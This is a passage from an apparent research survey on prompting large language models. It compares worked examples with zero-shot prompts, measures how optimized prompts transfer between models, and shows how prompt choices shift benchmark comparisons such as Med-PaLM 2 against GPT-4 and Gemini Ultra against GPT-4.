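| Model and test | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
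|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, geometry | 66.2% | 65.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 86.7% | 88.0% | 86.3% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, detective stories | 76.0% | 74.0% | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.2, geometry | 76.0% | 74.7% | 75.4% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.2, number theory | 89.6% | 91.1% | 88.6% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.2, detective stories | 80.5% | 82.5% | 83.8% | 85.7% |

Qwen3-14B gained 6.9 points on geometry, all of it between 64 and 128 examples, but lost 3.2 points on the detective stories. GPT-5.2 stayed level on geometry and gained 5.2 points on the detective stories. The detective-story test seems to have had only 154 questions, judging by its percentages, so GPT-5.2's gain is about eight questions and could be due to chance.

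The order of the examples sometimes mattered more than their number. Chung and colleagues converted each demonstration into a vector and arranged the demonstrations so that the path from one to the next turned as little as possible. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the vectors in order, the turn at position i is:

> θᵢ = arccos( (eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁) · (eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ) / (‖eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁‖ ‖eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ‖) )

A small angle means that the subject matter keeps changing in roughly the same direction. Ordering 16 geometry examples this way raised GPT-5.2's score from 76.0% to 81.2%. Increasing the number of examples to 128, still ordered this way, lowered the score to 76.0%. In another test with a different embedding model, GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% when 16 examples followed a smooth path and 72.7% when the same examples followed a path with sharp turns.

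When the researchers turned off Qwen3-14B's reasoning mode, its geometry score with 128 examples fell from 73.1% to 65.8%. They took this as a sign that a model needs to reason to learn from long prompts. But reasoning also helps on geometry without examples, so this result alone doesn't show that reasoning made the examples more useful. With the mode on, the model's reasoning was 24% shorter with 128 examples than with 16, and its accuracy was higher, so shorter reasoning is not always worse.

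### Do the findings conflict?

The results from Wang and colleagues and Chung and colleagues are compatible because the baselines differ. One team compared one to three examples with none, while the other compared 128 with 16. A few examples could lower accuracy, and increasing the number to over a hundred could recover some of the loss. Higher accuracy with 128 examples than with 16 doesn't show that either prompt is better than no examples.

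The examples also differed greatly in length and in how they were chosen. The 128 demonstrations had to fit within about 131,000 tokens, so they averaged at most about 1,000 tokens each, far fewer than the R1 traces for AIME. The same demonstrations were used for every question, whereas the R1 traces came from the most similar problems available. Chung and colleagues found that similar examples can mislead a model, which fits the poor results with retrieved traces.

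The conflict is more direct in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which tested distilled DeepSeek models with five worked examples and with none, and usually found large gains.

| Distilled model | MATH, no examples | MATH, five examples | AIME 2024, no examples | AIME 2024, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 29.4% | 67.2% | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 64.3% | 66.7% | 36.7% | 23.3% |
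| 14B | 35.3% | 72.1% | 6.7% | 33.0% |
| 32B | 42.3% | 79.0% | 10.0% | 43.3% |

The scores without examples are suspiciously low. The 7B model solved 6.7% of the AIME 2024 problems in this experiment, but Wang and colleagues measured 42% for the same model on AIME 2025. Without examples, the models here often wrote fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning or got stuck repeating text. The 32B model used phrases that signal reconsideration, such as "Wait", an average of 414 times per AIME problem without examples and fewer than three times with them.

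The examples probably corrected a set-up problem that other researchers had avoided. The 8B model's results support this: it had by far the best AIME score without examples and was the only one of the four models to do worse with them. Ge and colleagues also found that one example worked better than several, which agrees with the finding that extra traces do more harm.

### No examples against a few on recent models

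Worked examples have also lost much of their value for recent models that are not trained to reason at such length. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three small models from 2024 on GSM8K, including Mathstral, which Mistral had specialized for mathematics. The self-written examples below came from solutions that the models produced when instructed to reason and that passed an answer check.

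| Model | Question only | Instruction to reason | Eight dataset examples | Eight self-written examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 73.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 86.4% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 79.8% | 82.0% |

Self-written examples beat the dataset's human-written ones by 12.5, 5.1 and 2.2 points. Both sets used randomly chosen training questions, so better retrieval doesn't explain the gain. But self-written examples changed scores by only −0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 points compared with the bare instruction. For these models, a large advantage over human-written examples mostly means that the human-written examples lowered scores. Llama, the weakest of the three, gained more with 16 self-written examples, which raised its score to 84.4%.

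*TEMPER* (2026) reports a similar loss with hand-written examples. Instruction-tuned open models averaged 74.9% on GSM8K with eight examples and 80.9% with only an instruction to reason.

Some apparent gains from examples come from how researchers score the answers. GSM8K's own solutions put the final answer after a special mark. When a program looked for that mark, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.0% with one dataset example and 81.1% with 16. When Pushkin and colleagues had a model extract the answers from the same responses, the scores were 86.9% and 84.5%. The extra examples had taught the model the answer format, while its accuracy in mathematics had fallen slightly.

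*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* identified a related problem in common testing software, which took the last number in a response as the answer even when the prompt required a boxed answer. This mostly lowered scores for prompts without examples. After correcting for it, the researchers found that retrieved examples seldom helped. Replacing half the text in the examples with "XXX" barely changed accuracy in most cases, which suggests that strong models largely ignored the content.

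Worked examples still helped weaker and older models. With the corrected scoring, they improved the results of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and the original Qwen-7B, but not those of Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5-1.5B. Size alone does not explain this difference, since a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters did best without examples while two older ones with 7 billion improved with them. *FewMMBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that handle images as well as text. Examples added little for models already trained to follow instructions, and much more for models without that training.

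Examples can help one model and hurt another on the same task. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), two examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lowered the larger Llama 3.3 70B's score by 0.27. The best number of examples ranged from none to eight across five models. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning about altered everyday situations, a 2025 version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from a perfect score to between 88% and 98% when the prompt included examples.

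### When the examples contain the rule

Examples remain necessary when the question alone does not explain the task. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, studied puzzles in which a model must infer a rule, such as how to change a grid of symbols, from pairs of inputs and outputs. These pairs are the model's only evidence of the rule.

Across 16 models and nine tests, accuracy was on average 5.1 points lower when models were asked to reason first than when they answered immediately. One cause seems to be that reasoning puts more text between the examples and the answer. When models recited Shakespeare's sonnets before answering, accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. Reasoning models used about 40 times as many tokens as ordinary models that answered directly, but did no better.

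Every prompt in this work contained examples, and none of the examples included rationales. The work therefore doesn't test whether models do better without worked examples, although Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that they do.

Very recent models can still learn a task from examples. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models had to name the item two steps to the right in a layout of fruit names, but the only instruction was to complete the pattern. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 examples and its reasoning turned off.

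### What developers advise

DeepSeek warned in 2025 that the usual worked examples might lower R1's performance, and it tested the model without them. In its 2024 guide to its reasoning models, OpenAI called instructions to think step by step unnecessary and warned that examples or other added material could lower accuracy. As of August 2025, OpenAI still advised against chain-of-thought prompts in its guide.

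The advice is different for base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) found that longer rationales in the examples generally raised base models' scores on 500 problems from MATH. The paper used no examples for harder problems, because demonstrations can limit how long a model reasons. Some base models did well without examples, including one from the newer Qwen3.5 family, but GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much worse.

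## Prompts built for one model and tested on others

Developers often replace one model with another and keep the old prompt. The prompt may then help less, or even lower the new model's accuracy. Tests of prompt transfer measure these effects.

Most recent tests use prompts from an optimizer, a program that tries many versions of a prompt on training questions and keeps the ones that give a particular model the highest scores. A language model usually proposes the revisions. The tests measure how much a prompting gain depends on the model, but they are only indirect evidence about demonstrations because the finished prompts are mainly instructions, though some include worked examples.

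### Reading a transfer table

A transfer table has a row for each source model and a column for each target. The invented example below gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a plain prompt. The bold figures on the diagonal show how each model did with its own prompt.

| Prompt built for | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **+6.0** | +3.0 | +1.0 |
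| Model B | +4.0 | **+5.0** | −0.5 |
| Model C | +1.5 | +2.0 | **+0.2** |

Comparing figures within a column is safer than comparing them within a row, because each column has one target model and one baseline. Model A's prompt raised A's accuracy by 6 points and B's by only 3, but B may have had less room to improve. B's own prompt raised its accuracy by 5 points, so A's prompt gave B three-fifths of the gain that B's own prompt did.

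The retained share expresses this as a ratio. If A(t, s) is the accuracy of target t with the prompt built for source s, then:

> retained share = (A(t, s) − A(t, plain)) / (A(t, t) − A(t, plain))

For model B with A's prompt, the retained share is 3.0 / 5.0, or 60%. For model C, the share is 500% with A's prompt and −250% with B's, although neither prompt changed C's accuracy by more than a point. C's own prompt barely raised its accuracy, so dividing by that gain magnifies tiny differences. If a model's own prompt lowers its accuracy, a borrowed prompt that also lowers it gets a positive share. The measure is useful only when the own-prompt gain is clearly larger than chance variation.

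The problem also occurs in real results. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026) tested four small Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models that can answer with or without reasoning first. For each model, they used GPT-5.4-mini to analyze the questions on which reasoning changed whether the answer was right, and GPT-5.4 to condense the lessons into brief advice. They then tried each model's advice on the other models, with reasoning turned off.

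On two of the four programming tasks, a model's own prompt raised accuracy by 6.0 and 3.6 points, and borrowed prompts raised it by 4.4 and 2.7, about three-quarters as much. On the other two, a model's own prompt raised accuracy by 3.5 and 0.8 points, but borrowed prompts lowered it by 0.7 points on each. The retained share of the gain was therefore −20% on one task and −88% on the other, even though the loss in points was the same.

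The shares of the gain retained on the four tasks average only 10%. The average gain across the tasks was 3.5 points with a model's own prompt and 1.4 points with a borrowed one, so borrowed prompts retained about 40% of the gain. Dividing the average gains is safer because a task with little gain can't dominate the result.

### How often borrowed prompts help

In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran six prompt optimizers on eight models, with 559 chess puzzles for training and 559 for testing. A model solves a puzzle only if it finds every move in the reference solution. To test transfer, they tried the best prompt from each of seven models on the other seven. They did not transfer a prompt from the eighth model, GPT-5.6 Luna, because its best prompt was the one it had started with.

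Of the 49 pairs, 31 improved, 16 got worse and two did not change. If improvements and losses were equally likely, the 47 changes would include about 23.5 improvements, with a standard deviation of 3.4, so the actual number is 2.2 standard deviations higher. However, the pairs are not independent, since each prompt appears in seven of them. The prompt built for Jev 1.13 improved all seven other models, while the one for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite made five of the seven worse. The other five prompts led to losses in 11 of 35 pairs.

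The researchers also chose the source prompts by their scores on the same test puzzles they used for the table. This probably inflates the prompts' scores, especially on the models they were built for, so retained shares calculated from this table would tend to be too low.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) optimized a prompt separately for each of 11 Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini models and tried it on the other ten. They used 400 language inference questions, which ask whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Prompts optimized for other models lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4%, or about six questions.

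The different starting prompts may explain part of the contrast with chess. The starting chess prompt was a single sentence asking for the best move, so almost any sensible advice could have helped. The optimization for language inference was also brief, with 20 steps of 20 questions each, and may not have produced much that could transfer.

Much more of the benefit carried over in a test on creative writing. In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) searched for sets of ten instructions that lead a model to give varied answers to the same open-ended request. The program picks one of the ten at random for each response. Another model then rates the responses from 1 to 5 for quality, diversity (how much they differ from each other) and novelty (how much they differ from the first model's usual responses).

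Qwen3-1.7B's own instructions raised its diversity score by 2.29 points. With instructions from two other small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, it achieved 64–67% of that gain and 79–83% of the gain in novelty. On three other target models, instructions from other models produced 84–112% of the diversity and novelty gains that each target's own instructions did. These percentages are more reliable than most because the gains from the targets' own instructions were large, but they come from one set of 95 requests and a single search for each source model.

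The choice of optimizer can matter more than the model a prompt was built for. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) tested an optimizer that takes images into account when it revises a prompt, using questions about medical and everyday images. Qwen3.5-4B averaged 75.0% with the prompt this optimizer built for it, and 71.5% to 73.1% with prompts it built for three other models. With a prompt built for it by TextGrad, a competing optimizer, Qwen3.5-4B averaged 70.3%. The borrowed prompts thus kept between 26% and 60% of the new optimizer's lead over TextGrad.

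### Shortened examples

Only one of the tables concerns worked examples directly. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) started with a 1,749-character prompt that showed a model how to turn programming requests into logical statements. A program then deleted pieces of the prompt as long as the model still gave the same output. It removed 65% of the text on average, and usually more for larger models.

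The researchers then swapped the shortened prompts among six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. At temperature 0, which makes a model's output as predictable as possible, 22 of the 30 transferred prompts led to valid output, with an average accuracy of 78.1%. At temperature 0.5, which allows more variation, 28 did, with an average accuracy of 75.1%. Counting the failures as zero lowers the averages to 57% at temperature 0 and 70% at temperature 0.5.

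The shortest prompts generally transferred worst.

| Source model and temperature | Approximate length in tokens | Other models giving valid output | Average accuracy when borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, 0 | 29 | 4 of 5 | Below 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 0 | 63 | 0 of 5 | None valid |
| Gemma 2 9B, 0 | 90 | 5 of 5 | 96.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 0.5 | 97 | 5 of 5 | 93.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B, 0 | 153 | 5 of 5 | 88.8% |

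The two results for Qwen2.5-32B are the most informative because they share a source model. Its 63-token prompt did not help any other model, while its 97-token prompt worked on all of them. Alfageeh and colleagues suggest that heavy shortening removes text that one model can do without but others need. A strong model may fill in details that a weaker one needs stated explicitly.

The test used only two pairs of programming requests, which each model processed ten times, so it is weak evidence about other tasks. It also measured whether a prompt still worked after parts of it were removed, not whether it outperformed a plain prompt, so the results can't be used to calculate how much of a prompt's gain carries over to another model.

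### From weaker models to stronger ones

Jev 1.13 solved 7.27% of the chess puzzles with the starting prompt, but its optimized prompt raised the stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.49% to 17.59%. Optimizing prompts on DeepSeek itself raised it to 16.28% with the best optimizer. The gains are 3.10 and 1.79 points, so the retained share is 173%. The comparison is biased towards the borrowed prompt, because the researchers picked it as the best of Jev's, while the 16.28% is an average over three optimized prompts.

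The gain of 3.10 points is about 17 puzzles. Lesort and colleagues found it statistically significant, but their test accounts only for variation between repeated runs on the same puzzles. Across different sets of puzzles, the standard error of the difference could be as much as 2.2 points, so a new set might give a noticeably different gain.

Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026) provide a second case in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*. They trained a small model to write prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task was to find the first mistake in a written explanation of how to close a series of nested brackets. They then tested the prompts on a smaller and a larger Gemini model.

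| Model | Starting prompt | Prompt built for Flash | Gain | Share of errors eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.5% | 47.5% | 5.0 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.0% | 91.0% | 28.0 | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5% | 80.0% | 7.5 | 27% |

The test had fewer than 50 questions. The scores for Pro and Flash-Lite are consistent with a set of 40, which would mean Pro gained three correct answers and Flash-Lite two. The standard error of Pro's gain would then be over 9 points, so only Flash's gain is clearly larger than chance. The researchers did not build prompts for Pro or Flash-Lite, so the share of a tailored prompt's gain that transferred to them is unknown.

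The creative-writing results are stronger evidence. Instructions built for Qwen3-1.7B raised the diversity score of the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B by 2.62 points, compared with 2.47 for instructions built for the larger model. They also reduced response quality less, by 0.45 points instead of 0.67. The same instructions raised diversity by only 1.28 points on Qwen3-32B, so a larger target model does not always gain more.

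According to Lesort and colleagues, research from 2022 found that prompts optimized for small models worked on larger ones, but prompts optimized for large models transferred less well to smaller ones. If this held generally, optimizing prompts on a small model would save money, because running thousands of trials on one is cheaper.

These results do not show that weak models write good prompts for strong ones. In the chess experiments, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solved 55% of the puzzles, proposed the revisions for every target. It based its advice for Jev, a far weaker model, on Jev's scores and failures. A separate model also wrote the instructions in the creative-writing experiments. In self-generation, however, the source model has to write the text itself.

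### Advice about the task and corrections for one model

A prompt can improve accuracy by giving advice about the task or by correcting a habit of one model. The advice should help any model that does not already follow it, but the correction helps only models with the same habit and may mislead others.

One prompt from Faisal and colleagues contains both generally useful advice and advice that matters only to some models. The task is to predict whether a short Python program will fail. One program compares each item in a list with zero. If an item is an empty string, Python stops with an error because it can't compare text with a number. A small model answering without reasoning predicted that the program would run normally. The optimized prompt tells the model to check the type of each value, which is sound advice for anyone reading Python. It also warns against repairing malformed input,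 which matters only to a model that tends to make such repairs.

A prompt that helps one model can harm another that makes fewer of the errors it corrects. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, and a prompt fixes 40% of those errors but spoils 2% of the answers that were right. The model gains 12 correct answers and loses 1.4, a net gain of 10.6. Now suppose a second model also gets 30 questions wrong, but only a third of its errors are of the kind the prompt addresses. The prompt fixes 4 of those 10 errors and still spoils 1.4 right answers, so the net gain is 2.6, about 25% of the first model's gain. If only a tenth of the errors are of that kind, the prompt fixes 1.2 and the second model ends up slightly worse off.

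The language-inference results fit this account. With a borrowed prompt, the models gave the same answer as before to 90.4% of the questions on average. If every change was between a right and a wrong answer, about 4.1% of all answers became right and about 5.5% became wrong.

Chlenski and colleagues also looked at how prompts changed each model's confidence in the possible answers. When two models received the same new prompt, the changes in one model's confidence explained on average less than 10% of the variation in the other's. This was true even of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose confidence levels were otherwise very similar. Two models can therefore agree on most questions and still respond differently to a change of prompt.

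Optimizers may add to the problem. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *No Loss, No Gain* that methods which revise a prompt after each batch of failures gradually fill it with details about particular questions. Their method, GRACE, periodically condenses the prompt and replaces narrow rules with general ones. They report that prompts built this way for DeepSeek-V3 transferred better than those from competing optimizers. Still, the transferred prompts helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 less than they had helped DeepSeek-V3, and sometimes lowered accuracy.

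Worked examples may transfer between models less well than instructions. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained up to 7.6 points on the chess puzzles from optimizers that added solved positions, but less than a point from GEPA, which mainly rewrites the instructions after reading descriptions of a model's failures. Flash Lite's best prompts were about 78% examples, and the one chosen for the transfer table lowered the scores of most other models. Jev gained most from GEPA, and Jev's prompt helped every model. But these are only two prompts, and the researchers did not test the instructions and examples separately on other models.

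### Differences in output format

A prompt built for another model can also fail because the model being tested gives a correct answer in a form that the scoring program can't read. Conversely, an optimized prompt can score well mainly because it corrects one model's formatting.

Formatting errors varied widely in the chess experiments. With the starting prompt, Muse Spark 1.2 gave an illegal move 9.0% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite 4.9% of the time, although the prompt listed the legal moves. Lesort and colleagues suggest that bad formatting caused some of these failures. Better formatting instructions could raise the two models' scores without improving their chess.

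Jev can't make this kind of mistake because it chooses a move from the list and does not write text. Any improvement from its optimized prompt had to come from choosing better moves. That may be why the prompt was useful to so many other models, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied formatting details such as spacing and punctuation in prompts with a few examples. The accuracy of Llama 2 13B differed by up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning. How well a format worked on one model was only weakly related to how well it worked on another. A prompt that gives general advice may therefore still have a layout fitted to one model.

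Scoring rules can hide or exaggerate such differences. In the experiments with shortened prompts, Qwen2.5-72B sometimes described a logical relationship in words instead of using the required symbols. Alfageeh and colleagues counted those answers as correct. A stricter scoring program would have marked them wrong, and the transfer table would have shown a failure unrelated to the model's understanding of the task.

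### Whether the target can follow the prompt

Sayana and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum level of ability to carry out the steps in an optimized prompt. Their prompts told the model to distrust the written explanation, work through the brackets itself and compare the results. Tracking a long series of brackets is difficult, so Flash-Lite may have understood the instructions but been unable to carry them out.

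Ability can't fully explain the results, because Pro gained much less than Flash and finished 11 points below it with the same prompt. Pro had scored higher than Flash with the starting prompt, so it was presumably able to follow the steps. The prompt may have addressed mistakes that Flash makes and Pro doesn't, or it may have replaced a method that already worked for Pro.

Other results are also mixed. The smallest target in the creative-writing experiments, Qwen3-1.7B, kept the least of the diversity gain from borrowed instructions, which is consistent with the idea of a minimum ability. With shortened prompts, Qwen2.5-72B scored 90.8% using its own and 100% using those from three smaller models. Its own prompt had lost more text, so the smaller models' prompts probably included details missing from its own.

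Chlenski and colleagues tried to measure how easily a prompt can steer each model. For every question, they compared the gap between the source's and the target's original confidence with the change the source's prompt produced in the target. A correlation of 1 would mean the target's confidence moved towards the source's in exact proportion to the gap. The average correlation was 0.71 for Qwen2.5-14B and −0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B.

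One weakness of this measure is that the target's original confidence is used to calculate both the gap and the change. If the target was unusually confident on one question, almost any new prompt may lower that confidence, and most other models will have been less confident to begin with. The target then appears to move towards the source even if the prompt contains nothing specific to the source. The evidence would be more convincing if the target moved further towards the prompt's source than towards other models.

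### Adapting a prompt to a new model

The simplest remedy for a prompt that transfers badly is to run the optimizer again on the new model, but this takes a lot of computation for many prompts. *PromptBridge* (2025) describes a method that needs less. The method optimizes separate prompts for the old and new models on a small set of tasks, then learns from these pairs how a prompt for the old model should change to suit the new one. After that, it can rewrite prompts for other tasks without a new search. In the paper's experiments, the rewritten prompts improved accuracy after a change of model.

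The saving depends on the number of prompts. A developer with only one prompt would do better to optimize it directly, because PromptBridge needs searches on several tasks for both models before it can rewrite a prompt. It also seems better suited to differences that recur across tasks, such as the layout or level of detail that works best, than to mistakes that a new model makes on only one task.

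### Repeating named techniques on other models

A technique may transfer even if a particular prompt does not, because each model can get its own version of the prompt. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tested this on six models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama families. They used several popular techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting, emotional appeals, expert roles and instructions to reread the question. Almost none of the techniques produced a statistically significant difference on the reasoning tests. The study could have missed small effects, and chat models often reason without being asked, so telling them to reason adds little.

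The chess experiments are a more recent test of this kind, in which the same optimizers were run on models from several companies. The table shows the average change in puzzle accuracy for three of the optimizers. BootstrapFewShot adds examples the model answered correctly, GEPA mainly revises instructions, and SIMBA compares successful and failed attempts to decide which examples or rules to add.

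| Model | Starting accuracy | BootstrapFewShot | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5.8% | −0.8 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3% | +0.6 | +2.0 | Not applicable |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5% | +1.0 | +2.0 | +0.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6% | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5% | +0.1 | +1.8 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | +6.1 | +0.7 | +7.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | −8.5 | −0.2 | No change |
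| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9% | −3.0 | +0.3 | +0.8 |

Tested on Flash Lite alone, BootstrapFewShot would have looked very effective and GEPA almost useless, but GEPA usually did better on the other models. Starting accuracy is a poor predictor of the gain, since the three strongest models include both the largest improvement and the largest loss.

BootstrapFewShot is close to self-generation with an answer check, but here it is a narrower test. The examples in the sample prompts from Lesort and colleagues contain a position, a list of legal moves and the chosen move, but no rationale. Any model that solved the same position would have given the same answer, apart from differences in notation. The model therefore affects which positions appear in the prompt much more than what is written about them.

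The two models that BootstrapFewShot hurt most, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark, were the only ones in the table that wrote long responses, averaging about 1,500 and 8,200 tokens per position with the starting prompt. The other text-generating models wrote about 12 to 15 tokens. Examples that give only a move may have led Luna and Muse Spark to reason less, as answer-only examples did in the GSM8K experiments by Ariel and colleagues. The chess results don't include the two models' response lengths with these examples, which would help test this explanation.

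## What shared prompts do to comparisons between models

A prompt can help one model and do little for another, so the choice of prompt can decide which model scores higher. Evaluators can give every model the same prompt or tune a prompt for each.

Using a shared prompt prevents experimenters from favouring one model by working harder on its prompt, and it makes the test easy for others to repeat. It also resembles ordinary use, since most people never tune their prompts. Stanford University's collection of tests, HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), uses shared prompts. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* that HELM's designers chose simple, generic prompts to encourage models that don't need "model-specific incantations".

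The argument for separate prompts is that a format that works well on one model may work badly on another, as Sclar and colleagues found. Scores from a shared prompt therefore partly reflect how well the prompt suits each model. A company choosing a model for a product will tune the prompt anyway, so it needs to know how well each model does after tuning. But with separate prompts, the tester may work harder on a favoured model's prompt, or may overfit by choosing prompts that do well on the questions used to develop them but not on new ones.

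### Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4

Google made Med-PaLM 2 by training its PaLM 2 model further on medical questions. Whether Med-PaLM 2 beats GPT-4 on MedQA depends on the prompts. The scores below come from the paper that introduced Med-PaLM 2, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), and from Nori and colleagues.

| Method | Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, answers only | 79.7% | 81.4% |
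| Examples with clinicians' rationales, one answer | Not reported | 83.8% |
| Examples with clinicians' rationales, vote among 11 answers | 83.7% | Not reported |
| Ensemble refinement | 85.4% | Not reported |
| Medprompt | Not reported | 90.2% |

In ensemble refinement, the model writes 11 answers with reasoning, reads them all and writes an improved one. It repeats the last step 33 times, and the most common answer becomes the final one.

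Med-PaLM 2's best published score was 86.5%, from a variant that Google had trained only on MedQA. This is 5.1 points above GPT-4 with five plain examples but 3.7 points below GPT-4 with Medprompt. When both models had five plain examples, GPT-4 led by 1.7 points, about one standard error. Changing the examples could shift a score by more than that, since GPT-4 scored 83.9% with a different five.

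The ranking also changes on PubMedQA. With plain examples, Med-PaLM 2 led GPT-4 by 79.2% to 75.2%. Google then tried more prompts on development questions and raised Med-PaLM 2's score to 81.8%. GPT-4 reached 82.0% with Medprompt, which is one more correct answer out of 500 questions.

Nori and colleagues pointed out that Google had picked the best of several methods for each test, whereas they used a single method for GPT-4 throughout. However, they had developed that method on GPT-4 and did not try it on Med-PaLM 2. They also stressed that Medprompt needs only five calls per question, compared with 44 for ensemble refinement. The five calls exclude the preparation stage, which would add eight calls per test question if GPT-4 wrote one rationale for each of MedQA's 10,178 training questions.

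A plain prompt can also suit one version of a model better than another. With five plain examples, GPT-4's base version scored 86.1% and the released model scored 81.4%. The released model probably still had most of the relevant knowledge, since Medprompt raised its score to 90.2%.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

When Google introduced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it advertised a score of 90.0% on MMLU next to 86.4% for GPT-4. It noted in a footnote that the prompting techniques differed. The technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives results for both models with several prompting methods.

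| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Single answer without written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Vote among 32 reasoned answers | 85.0% | About 87.3% |
| Vote if enough answers agree, otherwise the single answer | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 leads with every method except the last, which Google devised. If enough of the 32 reasoned answers agree, that method uses the most common one. Otherwise, it uses the answer the model gives without reasoning. Google set the threshold for agreement separately for each model, using validation questions.

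The scores show why this method helped Gemini so much. Let c be the share of questions on which enough answers agree. Compared with the single answer, the combined method changes the result only on those questions. Compared with the vote, it changes the result only on the others. So for Gemini:

> c × (vote accuracy − single-answer accuracy, where answers agree) = 90.0 − 84.0 = 6.0
>
> (1 − c) × (single-answer accuracy − vote accuracy, where they do not) = 90.0 − 85.0 = 5.0

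If enough answers agreed on 80% of questions, the vote would be 7.5 points more accurate than the single answer on those questions and 25 points less accurate on the remaining 20%. Gemini's written reasoning must therefore have lowered its accuracy considerably on questions where too few answers agreed. GPT-4 gained nothing from switching back to the single answer, so its reasoning apparently did not have this weakness.

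Google applied the same procedure to both models and tuned it to each, which is fairer than comparing 90.0% with 86.4%. But the procedure corrects a problem that Gemini had and GPT-4 did not. A team working mainly with GPT-4 might have found a method that helped GPT-4 more.

Other comparisons in the same report also mix methods. On GSM8K, Gemini Ultra's 94.4% came from a vote among 32 answers, while Claude 2's 88.0% came from a prompt with no examples. On MATH, Gemini's 53.2% is 0.3 points above the GPT-4 score from Google's own test, but 2.9 points above an outside team's figure.

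### Medical models and the models they came from

Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, tested whether extra medical training still helps when every model gets a suitable prompt. They compared seven medical language models with the general models from which developers had made them, using 13 sets of medical questions. In the main experiment, they chose the prompts as follows:

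1. They generated ten prompt formats, added a standard one, and drew ten sets of three examples from the training questions.
2. They tried all 110 combinations on up to 500 validation questions and kept the best combination for each model.
3. They compared each pair of models on separate test questions, and counted a win only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

With examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. Without examples, they won 9.4%. That share rose to 70.5% when the researchers chose the prompt to suit the medical model, gave the same prompt to the general model and counted any lead as a win.

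The significance test accounts for much of the drop from 70.5% to 9.4%, and the fairer prompts account for only part of it. Two equally good models would each lead on about half of the tests, but each would have a statistically significant lead on only about 2.5%.

Many of the losses may reflect the format of the answers rather than medical ability. Another version of the test let the models choose only an option letter, which rules out unreadable answers. In that version, with three examples, the medical models lost only 14.7% of the comparisons and won 11.2%. Most of their apparent disadvantage disappeared, but they still showed no general advantage.

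Among the medical models, only BioMistral-7B won more often than it lost both with and without examples. With three examples, OpenBioLLM-70B won 30.8% of its comparisons and lost none, but without examples it won 7.7% and lost 23.1%. Clinical-Camel-70B showed the opposite pattern. Whether extra training seemed worthwhile therefore depended partly on whether the prompt contained examples.

For medical models that came with a recommended format, the researchers searched only over the ten sets of examples, which may have put those models at a slight disadvantage. The study also covered only questions with fixed answers, so the extra training might still help with other medical tasks.

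### Prompt optimization in HELM

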